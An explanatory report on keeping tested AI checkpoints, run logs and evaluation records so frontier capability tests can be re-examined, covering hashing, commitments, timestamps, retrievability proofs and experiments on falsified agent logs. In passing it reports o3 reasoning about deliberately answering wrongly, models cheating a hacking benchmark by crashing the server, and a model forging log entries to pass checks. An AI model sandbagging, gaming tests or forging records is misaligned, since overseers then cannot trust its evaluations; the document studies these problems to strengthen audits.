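# Preserving Tested Models and Evaluation Records So That Frontier AI Capability Tests Can Be Re-examined

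## What a capability test leaves behind, and why someone might want it later

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, built by a handful of companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Before releasing one, a developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do and focus mostly on dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer publishes the results alongside the model in a safety report called a system card, and uses them to help decide who gets access and which protections to add.

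Outsiders mostly have to trust the card. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a negative finding. One proposed answer is for the developer to keep the model it tested, the test code, the settings and the record of every attempt, so that an auditor can go back to them if something goes wrong. How much that would help depends on what a test leaves behind.

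### One test from start to finish

One of the hacking tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, concerns the web browser Firefox. The test begins with a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) saved at one moment in training. Anthropic saves several checkpoints during training, and there is also a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The results in the card come from the final checkpoint unless otherwise noted.

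A model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. It can also change with safety filters and with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any user's text. Anthropic's filter for hacking has two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and a second model decides whether to block whatever the probe flags. For the Firefox test, Anthropic turned off its default security mitigations. It most likely tested the final weights without the filters, but a reader has to infer that.

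The test also leaves behind its harness, the program that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what happens. Here the harness is a container (a sealed-off software environment) holding Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer defences. The model receives 50 categories of crash that an older Claude model found in Firefox 147 and must turn one into a working attack that copies a secret file. It gets five attempts per category, 250 in all. Each attempt scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for control of the processor's registers (roughly halfway to running code of the attacker's choice) and 1 for a full exploit.

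Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits and made at least partial progress in 218 attempts. Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, produced 221 full exploits and made at least partial progress in 225 attempts. Anthropic concluded from this that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but "not nearly as good at exploit development". The results summarize 250 long records in two percentages and one sentence.

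The same card contains a result that seems to conflict with that sentence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, ran an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 on three simulated network attacks, with a budget of 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. It judged Opus 5 similar to Mythos 5. Both findings may well be right. The snapshot, the tasks and the budget all differed, and a reader with only the card can't tell which difference explains the gap.

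### The artifacts

The table lists what an auditor would need to re-examine such a test. Most of the sizes are order-of-magnitude estimates because developers do not publish them.

| Artifact | What only it can settle | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Whether the tested model had an ability that nobody brought out at the time | Terabytes (two, for an assumed trillion weights at two bytes each) |
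| Configuration: system prompt, filter settings, token and time limits | The conditions under which the model ran | Kilobytes, though a filter that is itself a model takes far more |
| Harness code and containers | Which tools the model had, and whether they worked | Megabytes of code, gigabytes with containers |
| Task set and reference answers | Whether the tasks were solvable and the answers right | Megabytes to gigabytes |
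| Run logs | What the model did in each attempt, including steps that earned no marks | Gigabytes |
| Scoring rules and grader's decisions | Why an attempt got the mark it got | Kilobytes to megabytes |
| System card | What the developer told the public | Megabytes |

A run log is the full record of one attempt. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into what the model received, the loop of actions and replies that followed, and the final submission with its grading. The paper warns that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the model saw, because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider each contribute part of the text.

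Logs are large compared with ordinary office files but tiny next to model weights. In a worked example from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a model tried 40 hacking challenges ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That is at most a billion tokens, or roughly four gigabytes of plain text. Storing every call to the model in full multiplies this, because each call repeats the conversation so far. UK AISI's *Log Files*, the logging manual for its open-source test framework Inspect, reports that storing repeated messages once and compressing the rest makes logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller. Disk space is therefore a weak excuse for losing logs. There are stronger reasons not to keep weights, mainly that every extra copy could be stolen.

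No single artifact can replace the others. An Inspect log names the task file and the scoring code but does not replace them, so an old test can be re-run from its log only if that code still exists. By default, Inspect saves the raw traffic with the model for only the first few calls and any that failed. It also records the provider's request IDs, but these help only if the provider kept its own records of the requests.

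The configuration is the item in the table that a card most easily gets wrong. Six days after publishing the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) corrected a test setting from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". The error was probably harmless, but an outsider could not have caught it without the settings file, which tools such as Inspect can export from a saved log.

### Six explanations for one surprise

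Suppose a model's system card contains a sentence like the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5: "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." Some months after release, users show the model doing exactly that. (This is a hypothetical, not a claim about Opus 5.5.) There are at least six possible explanations, and several involve no misconduct, though the obvious conclusion is that the developer botched the test or hid the result.

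The developer may have tested a different version from the one it released. Outside testers also often work on early snapshots. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the snapshot tested by METR, a non-profit evaluator, was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released, so the results overstated the released model's ability. A mismatch could as easily understate it. Versions with the same weights can differ too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that share weights but have different safeguards. The remedy is to test the released version and test again when it changes.

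Or the testers had the right model, but their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, was too weak. Small choices in elicitation change scores. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the engine inside the Chrome browser, Anthropic ran Opus 5 once plainly and once with a harness that told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 of 16 possible flags. Anthropic had also raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12 so that the limit would not cut attempts short. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a larger difference from the ARC Prize organisation, which scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 63% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99% with another. If weak elicitation is the cause, developers need to put more effort into it and leave a wider margin when they interpret the results.

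A similar explanation is that the ability came from tools that nobody had built at the time of the test. If ARC Prize's second harness had appeared a year after the first, the same 36-point gap would reflect progress in tooling rather than too little effort by the testers. Telling these two explanations apart requires the old checkpoint, to confirm that the ability was latent in it, and a dated copy of the old harness, to establish what the testers could have used. If new tools explain the gap, the appropriate policy is to re-test released models periodically, since punishing the original testers would be unfair and would not help.

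The evidence may also have been in the logs all along. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a search tool and ran it over the centre's old test transcripts. In at least 4.8% of the logs from an internal hacking benchmark, the model had succeeded by cheating, crashing the target server with a generic flood attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. This finding lowers the scores rather than revealing a hidden ability, but it shows that archives can hold evidence nobody has read. In the Firefox test, 87 attempts by Opus 5 got only halfway, and an auditor could learn how close they came only from their logs. Testers who missed something should read more of their logs, but if they saw it and left it out, that is a matter for a regulator or a court. Logs don't record who read them, so an auditor would also want review notes and internal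 messages to tell which happened.

Logs can also show that a test was broken. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service job, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks: reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and errors in the database or the grading. On average, the models solved 20.8% of all the tasks five times out of five, and 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded. This implies that they met that standard on fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks, which from the scores alone would look the same as 25 tasks that were too hard. Faults can also inflate scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that a harness in the official τ-Bench code included real test examples in its prompt, a problem the researchers discovered only after their runs had finished.

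This kind of error is easy to correct if the answers have been kept. After publishing its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic found that the model had reached three answers on the web-research test BrowseComp by unintended routes. It marked them wrong without re-running anything, and the score went from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version of the test with several cooperating models, it flagged eleven answers and re-ran those problems with the unintended routes blocked; eight were still right. Re-running problems requires the model and the harness in addition to the logs needed for re-marking.

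Last, the model may have performed below its ability, usually because it refused. After a suspiciously low score on their hacking challenges, Dubois and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A keyword search caught only some of these refusals because models phrase them in many ways. Testing a version without refusal training solves this. A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contained a plan to answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing well. A log without such reasoning does not rule out sandbagging. Better prompts will not fix it, and it also casts doubt on the developer's other tests of the same model.

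More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A developer may have tested an early snapshot with a tight budget on a partly broken benchmark. But the explanations call for different remedies, from correcting a spreadsheet to taking enforcement action. Without preserved artifacts to show which explanations apply, each party can pick the one that suits it.

### Keeping, sealing, escrow and publishing

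Proposals in this area tend to run four different things together.

Retention means only that the developer still has the record. That was enough for the BrowseComp correction, where the developer wanted to know the answer, but it is not much use to a sceptic. Inspect allows a tester to load a log, change it and write it back to the same place. Edits can be legitimate, since graders have bugs, and Inspect's score-editing function preserves the old value along with the editor's name and reason. But the developer controls its own files, so keeping a log does not guarantee that it is unchanged.

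Sealing a file makes later changes to it detectable. Typically the developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and publishes the hash or gives it to an outsider without revealing the file's contents. The developer can still delete the file, and then the hash shows only that some file once existed.

Under escrow, someone other than the developer controls whether the material survives and when anyone may open it. Sealing is still useful, because a custodian who receives an unsealed archive in June cannot confirm that it matches what the testers had in March.

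Publishing an artifact lets anyone check it without asking permission. This works very well for the system card but can do harm with other artifacts. Hamin and Edelman found models searching the internet for answers to hacking challenges, so a public log of a solved task can make that task useless for later tests. Published weights cannot be recalled. For logs, Kirgis and colleagues suggest a middle course of redaction and gated access for independent evaluators, to address concerns about contamination, trade secrets and privacy.

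Keeping, sealing, depositing and publishing all apply to a record that already exists, so they cannot correct a mistake made during the test. If the testers ran the harness on the wrong checkpoint, the logs will describe the wrong checkpoint even if the developer does all four faultlessly.

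## How hashes, commitments and timestamps fix a record in time

Sealing a record takes very little computation. A cryptographic hash function produces the record's fingerprint. SHA-256, one of the most common, pads the file, cuts it into 64-byte blocks and mixes each block in turn into a 32-byte running value. The final value is the hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so nobody can tell from the hashes that the inputs differ only in the case of one letter.

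A developer can publish the hash of a secret log because nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown file. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash either, and brute force would take about 2^128 attempts. This second property matters more here, because it stops the developer from preparing two logs with the same hash in March and choosing in June which one to show. However, hash functions can become insecure over time. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Anyone sealing a record for decades should therefore expect to re-seal it with a newer function before the old one fails.

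Changing any byte changes the hash, even if the byte carries no meaning, so resaving a log with different spacing makes a genuine archive look forged. The usual remedy is to put the record in a canonical form before hashing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the guide to a public list of hashed security findings, prescribes sorted field names, no spaces between elements and a single text encoding.

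### Hiding a short answer

A commitment binds its author to a statement without yet revealing it. Suppose a developer wants to commit in March to a test result, "pass" or "fail", and reveal it in June. If it publishes the plain hash of the word, anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Having more possible results hardly helps. The Firefox test of Opus 5 could have ended with any number of full exploits from 0 to 250, and a laptop can hash all 251 numbers in a fraction of a second.

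The remedy is a nonce, a random number used once. The developer draws 32 random bytes r and publishes C = SHA-256(r ‖ m), where m is the message and ‖ means "followed by". To open the commitment, the developer reveals r and m so that anyone can recompute C. An outsider who guesses m correctly can't confirm the guess without r, which has 2^256 possible values. The developer can't find another r and m that give the same C.

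Anthropic published hashes without a nonce when it announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found many software vulnerabilities that nobody had yet fixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) listed 15 SHA-3 hashes of vulnerability reports and attack programs, and promised to publish each document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They concede in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

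A reader can rule out empty files, because anyone can compute the SHA-3 hash of an empty file and none of the 15 hashes matches it. A reader cannot rule out files of nonsense. The post also bases its argument on the difficulty of working back from a hash to a document, but that property keeps the documents secret. A different property, the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash, stops Anthropic from swapping a document later, since the company chooses both files. For the 224-bit hashes it used, finding such a pair takes about 2^112 attempts, which is still far out of reach.

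A hash without a nonce is enough for documents like these, because a page of technical detail plus an attack program is impossible to guess. Anthropic's later list hashes a record with named fields (project, title, severity, description, steps to reproduce the flaw and so on). None of the fields listed in the guide is a nonce, but the free text serves the same purpose. Evaluation results are often much more predictable, and a score sheet with a known layout and one unknown number needs a nonce.

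Bare hashes also reveal when the same file appears more than once. The Ramanujan Challenge, a contest run in July 2026 by a mathematics group at the Technion in Israel, asked people to prove formulas with the help of AI. The group's website, Ramanujan Machine (2026), publishes a table of the SHA-256 hash and arrival time of each submission. Two hashes occur twice, eight days and four days apart, so anyone can tell that one participant sent the same two files again. This is harmless in a contest, but in a list of test results, a repeated hash could let a competitor infer that nothing had changed between two versions of a model.

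### Chains and trees

A run log grows step by step, and a single hash at the end would not protect it while the test is running. A hash chain does. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, uses one in a proposed system of signed receipts for answers from AI models, where the answer arrives in pieces. The chain starts from a value computed from the user's request. For each piece i, the software hashes the piece together with its number to get H_i, and then computes

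chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i−1) ‖ H_i).

Every value in the chain depends on all the pieces before it. In a run log, the pieces would be the model's messages and tool calls. Deleting, reordering or inserting a tool call changes the final value. Cutting off the end is harder to catch, because the first 39 links of a chain of 60 are themselves a valid chain. To prevent this, Guan requires a signed closing statement on the last piece. A tester could get the same protection by sending the final value and the number of steps to an outsider as soon as the run stops.

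To check an early record in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute every link after it. The Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, avoids this. With eight logs, for example, the developer hashes each log, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four values. Repeating the pairing gives two values and then one, called the root. The developer publishes only the root. To prove that log 3 is in the tree, the developer gives the auditor the log and three hashes: those of log 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root.

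Each doubling of the number of logs adds one hash to the proof. Proving that one log is among 2^20 (about a million) therefore takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, while sending the hashes of all the logs would take over 33 megabytes. Privacy matters more for evaluations than the saved bandwidth. A developer can publish one root for all the logs of a system card and later show an auditor three disputed runs without revealing the rest. Each log should have its own nonce, because the proof exposes the hash of a neighbouring log, and without a nonce the auditor could guess the contents of a neighbour that contains little more than "fail".

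### Who vouches for the date

A hash contains no date. Anthropic's ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026, each with a "date committed". Anthropic (2026) says this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that the company published the ledger on 22 May and did not update it until it backfilled new findings about three months later. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misdated any entry, but for the backfilled ones an outsider has only the company's word that it made the commitment before the entry appeared.

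*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes the classic method. The author sends a hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and returns a signed certificate. (A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key.) This requires trusting the service, which could be bribed to backdate a certificate. To guard against this, each certificate includes a hash linking it to the previous one. To insert a backdated certificate, the service would have to change every later one, and its other customers already hold those. The paper also describes a design without a central service, in which the document's hash determines, unpredictably, which other users must sign and date it. From the mid-1990s Surety, a company built on this work, printed a summary hash of its certificates in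 the *New York Times* every week, which put the evidence into libraries around the world.

The version in common use is simpler. Under RFC 3161, an Internet specification from 2001, a client sends only a hash of the file to a timestamp authority. The authority signs the hash together with the time and a serial number and sends back a small token. The specification does not require linked certificates, so anyone who steals the authority's key can backdate tokens. A careful developer would therefore get tokens from two or three unrelated authorities and renew them before the keys expire.

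A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain date, but someone can also stamp an old record. To show that a run is recent, a tester can set the order of the tasks using a value nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's output from a public source of random numbers.

Public append-only logs also let outsiders see what else someone committed. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and made false certificates for sites including Google's. Google engineers responded with a system, described in RFC 6962 (2013), in which issuers enter certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees. The log's operator regularly signs the current root. Anyone can ask for a short proof that a given certificate is in the tree, and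 for another that today's tree begins with exactly the entries of last month's. An operator who deletes or alters an old entry can't produce the second proof. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so outsiders need to compare the signed roots they receive.

Anthropic promises never to remove hashes from its ledger, and it publishes a checksum with every snapshot. Checking this promise requires keeping old snapshots and comparing them, which is manageable with a few thousand entries. An independent log would automate the check and also confirm the entries' dates.

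Whoever records the time should not stand to gain from it. In the Ramanujan Challenge, the organisers' server recorded the times, and the last entry in the table arrived at 00:01:49 on 2 August, a few minutes after the 23:59 deadline the night before.

### Showing that a file still exists

Hashes, commitments and timestamps don't stop a developer from deleting the sealed file. Publishing the file in encrypted form can help. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians posted ten research questions in February 2026 and put the answers online in encrypted form until the 13th. Anybody could keep a copy, and the mathematicians only had to preserve a key. This approach is reasonable for run logs but terrible for the weights of a dangerous model, because a single leaked key would release the model permanently.

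Alternatively, the holder can prove at intervals that it still has the file. A checker could send a fresh nonce and ask for the hash of the nonce followed by the whole file, but the checker would need its own copy or a stock of answers prepared in advance, and the holder would have to read terabytes each time. In 2007 two groups published better schemes that rely on random sampling. Ateniese and colleagues called theirs provable data possession, and Juels and Kaliski called theirs proofs of retrievability.

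A Merkle tree gives the simplest version. Cut a two-terabyte checkpoint into blocks of four kilobytes, about 488 million of them, and publish the root when the file goes into storage. At each check, the verifier picks some blocks at random and the holder returns them with their proofs. If a fraction f of the blocks is missing, one random check lands on an intact block with probability 1 − f. All of c independent checks do so with probability (1 − f)^c, so the chance of finding the loss is

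1 − (1 − f)^c.

If 1% of the blocks are missing, the chance that 460 checks all miss the loss is 0.99^460, or about 0.0098, so the verifier finds it with about 99% probability. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the file. For this checkpoint, 460 blocks and their proofs come to roughly 2.3 megabytes, about a millionth of the checkpoint's size.

Small losses are harder to catch. If only 0.1% of the blocks are gone, 460 checks find the damage 37% of the time, and reaching 99% takes about 4,600. Repeating the 460 checks every month makes 5,520 in a year, which raises the detection rate to 99.6%. Even so, the checks will almost never find a single missing block among 488 million. Juels and Kaliski dealt with this by storing the file with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant data that the holder can use to rebuild missing pieces. Any loss too large to repair is then large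 enough for the checks to find, so a holder who keeps passing can produce the entire file.

The verifier must choose the blocks unpredictably, or the holder could keep just the ones it expects to need. The verifier also sees the sampled blocks, which is a problem when the file is secret. Ateniese and colleagues used mathematical tags that let the holder combine the sampled blocks into one short reply, and later schemes hide the combined blocks from the verifier too. These features make the method attractive for retired models, and some escrow proposals include it. The check would also work on a file of random numbers, so somebody has to confirm at the start that the file is a model.

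### Signed models

Users who download a model's publicly released weights also need to know that the files are the ones the developer released. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published the first stable version of a model-signing tool in 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It can also enter the signature in a public log run by the Sigstore project, which applies the ideas of Certificate Transparency to software. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue.

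For someone who downloads weights, this shows where the files came from and whether anyone has altered them. Customers of a closed model such as Opus 5 never receive the files, so they have nothing to check. The same manifest could still be useful inside the company. If the harness hashes the checkpoint before each test and records the hash in the run log, the log identifies one exact set of weights, which an auditor can later request.

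### What a valid seal leaves open

The link between log and model depends on the software that wrote the hash into the log. A harness that copies the hash from a settings file will record the right value even if the server is running the wrong model. Companies also often round a model's weights to fewer bits to run it more cheaply, which changes the hash of every file even though the model's behaviour may hardly change. A mismatch between the tested and released weights is therefore a reason to ask questions but does not prove substitution. Guan acknowledges that his receipts do not establish which weights produced an answer and that, if the signer is dishonest, they show only that it signed.

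A seal also cannot make a record true. Experimenters have produced false logs on purpose, and a false log verifies just as well as a genuine one. A seal preserves honest errors too, so if Anthropic had sealed its original BrowseComp score, the three wrongly credited answers would have been sealed with it. I think that would have been useful, because readers could have compared the correction with a dated original, but only if they already knew that a sealed number can be wrong.

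The hardest gap to close is that a developer can leave some runs uncommitted. Suppose a model scores above a developer's danger threshold in half of all test runs. A developer that runs the test three times and commits only the lowest result will report a score below the threshold seven times out of eight (1 − 0.5^3 = 0.875). The committed log will still be genuine, with a correct date and a matching hash.

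In mathematics, the temptation is instead to show only the successes. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company tried an unreleased model on the ten First Proof questions while the model was still in training. For some problems it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment", and it admitted that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. A hash posted before the answers came out could show that a proof was not copied from them, but not how many attempts had failed. When OpenAI later published solutions to ten long-standing problems, at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that the company did not say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

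An outsider can sometimes find a gap in a ledger by comparing it with other evidence. Garrity (2026) did this in June for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, a flaw that Anthropic had already named in public, and that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without disclosure. The dashboard now includes the flaw. Garrity could notice the omission only because Anthropic had mentioned the flaw elsewhere, so a test run that a developer never mentions would not show up in this kind of comparison.

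### Committing to the plan first

The gap narrows a good deal if the developer commits to a test plan before running the test. The plan would list the checkpoint's hash, the harness version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the token budget, the scoring rules and the grounds for discarding a run. The developer uses a nonce to commit to the plan, gets an outside timestamp and only then starts the test. For the Firefox test, an auditor would then expect exactly 250 logs, and if only 243 turned up, the developer would need to explain the missing seven.

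The second round of First Proof comes close to this without cryptography. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, announced the exercise in March, ran all the tests on their own cloud account and required every entrant to let them publish the outputs, logs and code. Four systems and ten problems should have given 40 solutions. The team received 39 and reported that one system failed on Problem 6 for technical reasons. In the first round, participants ran their own tests and chose what to post, so nobody could have noticed a missing solution.

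Registering a plan doesn't stop a developer from running the test privately beforehand and choosing the settings that gave the most convenient result. Private runs are less useful for this if an outsider picks the random seeds or some of the tasks after registration. Running the test on machines that an outsider controls, as First Proof did, makes it easier to count the runs made after registration.

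A developer could also register several plans, or several contradictory results, and open only the one that suits it. A single public, numbered list of all commitments guards against this if each one is expected to be opened or accounted for. Anthropic's ledger does part of this: a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date, and an edited finding gets a new entry. The Ramanujan organisers also had every version sent to them. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) counted 228 submissions and set aside 39 as older drafts of later ones, but could not count attempts that participants never sent.

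Good elicitation is partly improvised. When a model stops before finishing a task, the tester changes the prompt and tries again. A fixed test plan that forbade this would produce tidy records of weak tests. It is better to let testers depart from the plan, provided they commit each change, with its date and reason, before the next run starts. An auditor can then see, for example, that the testers tried four prompts, and in what order, and can ask why they stopped at the fourth.

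## Experiments on whether a run log can be trusted

A preregistered test plan helps an auditor only if the run logs are accurate. The harness that writes them may be buggy or, if the tester wants a particular result, designed to falsify them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) measures how far someone who was absent from a run can rely on the harness's logs.

They began by auditing the source code of 16 frameworks for running AI agents. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it, and the other thirteen don't keep even that. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. The frameworks are mostly coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The audit didn't cover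 UK AISI's Inspect, which would probably fail too because it lets a tester edit a saved log.

### What harnesses leave out

The experiments used five of these frameworks: three products for programmers (aider, cline and opencode) and two research tools (SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent). Each framework tried to fix fourteen software faults, twice each, with up to seven minutes per attempt. Eight of the faults were modelled on real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of bug fixes. The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5, another 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 more used GPT-5.5 on three of the frameworks.

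In a separate test, the researchers changed aider so that it falsified its log while running. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The harness sealed each log with a hash chain, and the chain passed verification on all 28 false logs because the harness had computed the hashes from the false text.

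SWE-agent's logs had gaps even though nobody had tampered with it. It accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 logs lacked at least one tool call that the model had made, and 37 of 412 calls were missing in total. Of those 37, 21 were sent together with other calls, 14 included a time-limit argument that GPT-5.5 tends to add and SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

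A capability test with this fault would give the model fewer useful turns than the tester intended. An auditor asking whether elicitation was too weak would want to know this, but the log looks complete. The size of the problem also depends on the model. An automatic comparison, which overlooked four of the 19 logs, found misleading gaps or entries in 15 of the 28 SWE-agent logs with GPT-5.5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4 with Sonnet 5. Of all 365 unaltered logs, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent rather than the other harnesses.

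### What readers notice

Three language models named the software fault in 74% to 91% of the first 140 runs when they had the log, and in 17% or less when they saw only the final code. They were much worse at spotting tampering. The researchers altered 115 logs in one place each, by deleting an entry, changing one (such as a failed test to a passed one) or inventing one. They revised the alterations until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy when it was shown beside the original.

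| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Genuine logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Sonnet 5 was the best of these readers, but it missed half the alterations. Gemini caught more, but it also flagged two in five genuine logs as altered. Readers had particular trouble with omissions. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 aider logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 genuine ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the genuine logs (11 of 14) than of those with a missing reply (8 of 14). Both caught the invented paragraph more often than the missing reply, with Sonnet 5 flagging it all 14 times and DeepSeek 11 times.

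The models also had to say which of the passages they cited rested on something other than the agent's own words, and they overstated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. A developer that asks a model to search its archive may learn a lot about what went wrong in a run, but it should not treat the model's confidence as verification.

### A second writer

The remedy that worked was a second log that the harness cannot write to. Any harness has to send requests to the model, and to get anything done it has to start programs and change files. Dai and colleagues recorded activity at both points. One process copied every request and reply. Another recorded each changed file, each program that started and, in later tests, the program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure.

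A script then compares the two logs in both directions, so no reader has to judge whether the account sounds right. An entry that appears only in the outside log was omitted by the harness, and one that appears only in the harness's log was fabricated or altered.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed every rule before the 84 GPT-5.5 runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or rewritten entries flagged none of the 84 clean logs. Its check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those logs, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them. To test whether the rules were too loose to catch anything, the researchers also compared 199 clean logs with the outside log of a different task, and the script flagged all 199. They later extended the test to cline and opencode, where it caught 52 of 56 alterations and again flagged no clean logs.

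Setting this up for a new harness takes some care. In an earlier round, the script wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs until the researchers exempted text that a harness legitimately writes itself. Running it adds only roughly a millisecond per model call. The outside log took up 2.78 times the space of the logs it checked, though 1.08 times would have been enough.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to forge entries that would pass. All 65 forgeries with newly written text failed, while all 35 that reused genuine model output from elsewhere in the run passed. A one-line change to the rules then caught all 50 attempts in the second round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline logs.

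The comparison skips the prompts that a harness writes, which is a problem when the dispute is about elicitation. It also can't check the text of the last tool output, because the harness never sends that back to the model. One of the two missed alterations changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in that text. In a hacking test, the last output may well be what shows whether the attack worked. The program's exit code helps if it reflects the result. When the researchers made a harness report failed tests as passed to both the model and the log, exit codes exposed all 11 cases.

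The more serious limitation is collusion, because the design assumes that whoever runs the second log is honest. If one party controls both logs, it can put the same false entries in each, and the comparison will find no difference. The researchers independently checked the GPT-5.5 runs by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. That check is not independent when a developer tests its own model, as in Anthropic's Firefox test of Opus 5, where Anthropic was the tester, the harness operator and the model provider. For such a test, someone else, such as an outside evaluator, would have to keep the second log, and it would still cover only the runs that passed through it.

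The experiments also covered runs of at most seven minutes, while Anthropic's ExploitBench attempts could last 12 hours. Long runs produce far more text that a harness might shorten or summarize, so their rate of harmless mismatches could be quite different.

### Replaying part of the work

An auditor can also check a record by repeating some of the computation. The same weights, input and software should produce the same output, so a forged reply will not match.

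The most detailed recent example concerns training rather than testing. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers a client that pays a company to fine-tune a model, or train it further, on the client's data. The company could skip steps or use the wrong settings and still deliver a plausible record. Under the proposed scheme, the company commits to a record of every training step, including the reported error and the size of the change to the weights, and saves the complete state every few steps. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after the company has sealed everything. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the training from there and requires the result to match bit for bit.

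In one trial, the researchers planted three frauds in a 100-step training run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The auditor drew ten steps at random and caught one fraud at step 35, where the recorded size of the weight change was zero but the replay produced about 0.085. It stopped there after repeating 34 steps, which took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself. Separate checks aimed at the other two frauds caught them.

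Random checking takes a lot of computation if there are few bad steps. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of five bad steps out of 100, an auditor must pick 37. If the company saved the training state every five steps, those picks fall in about 18 of the 20 intervals on average, so the auditor repeats most of the training. Xia and colleagues reduced the work by looking mainly at steps with unusual recorded values. This cut the median audit time by 49% when five steps had used too high a learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights), and by 67% when ten had. But when the fraud was skipping updates, the unusual values pointed to the wrong steps and the audit took 38% longer than random checking. The researchers also set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the frauds were, which a real auditor would not have.

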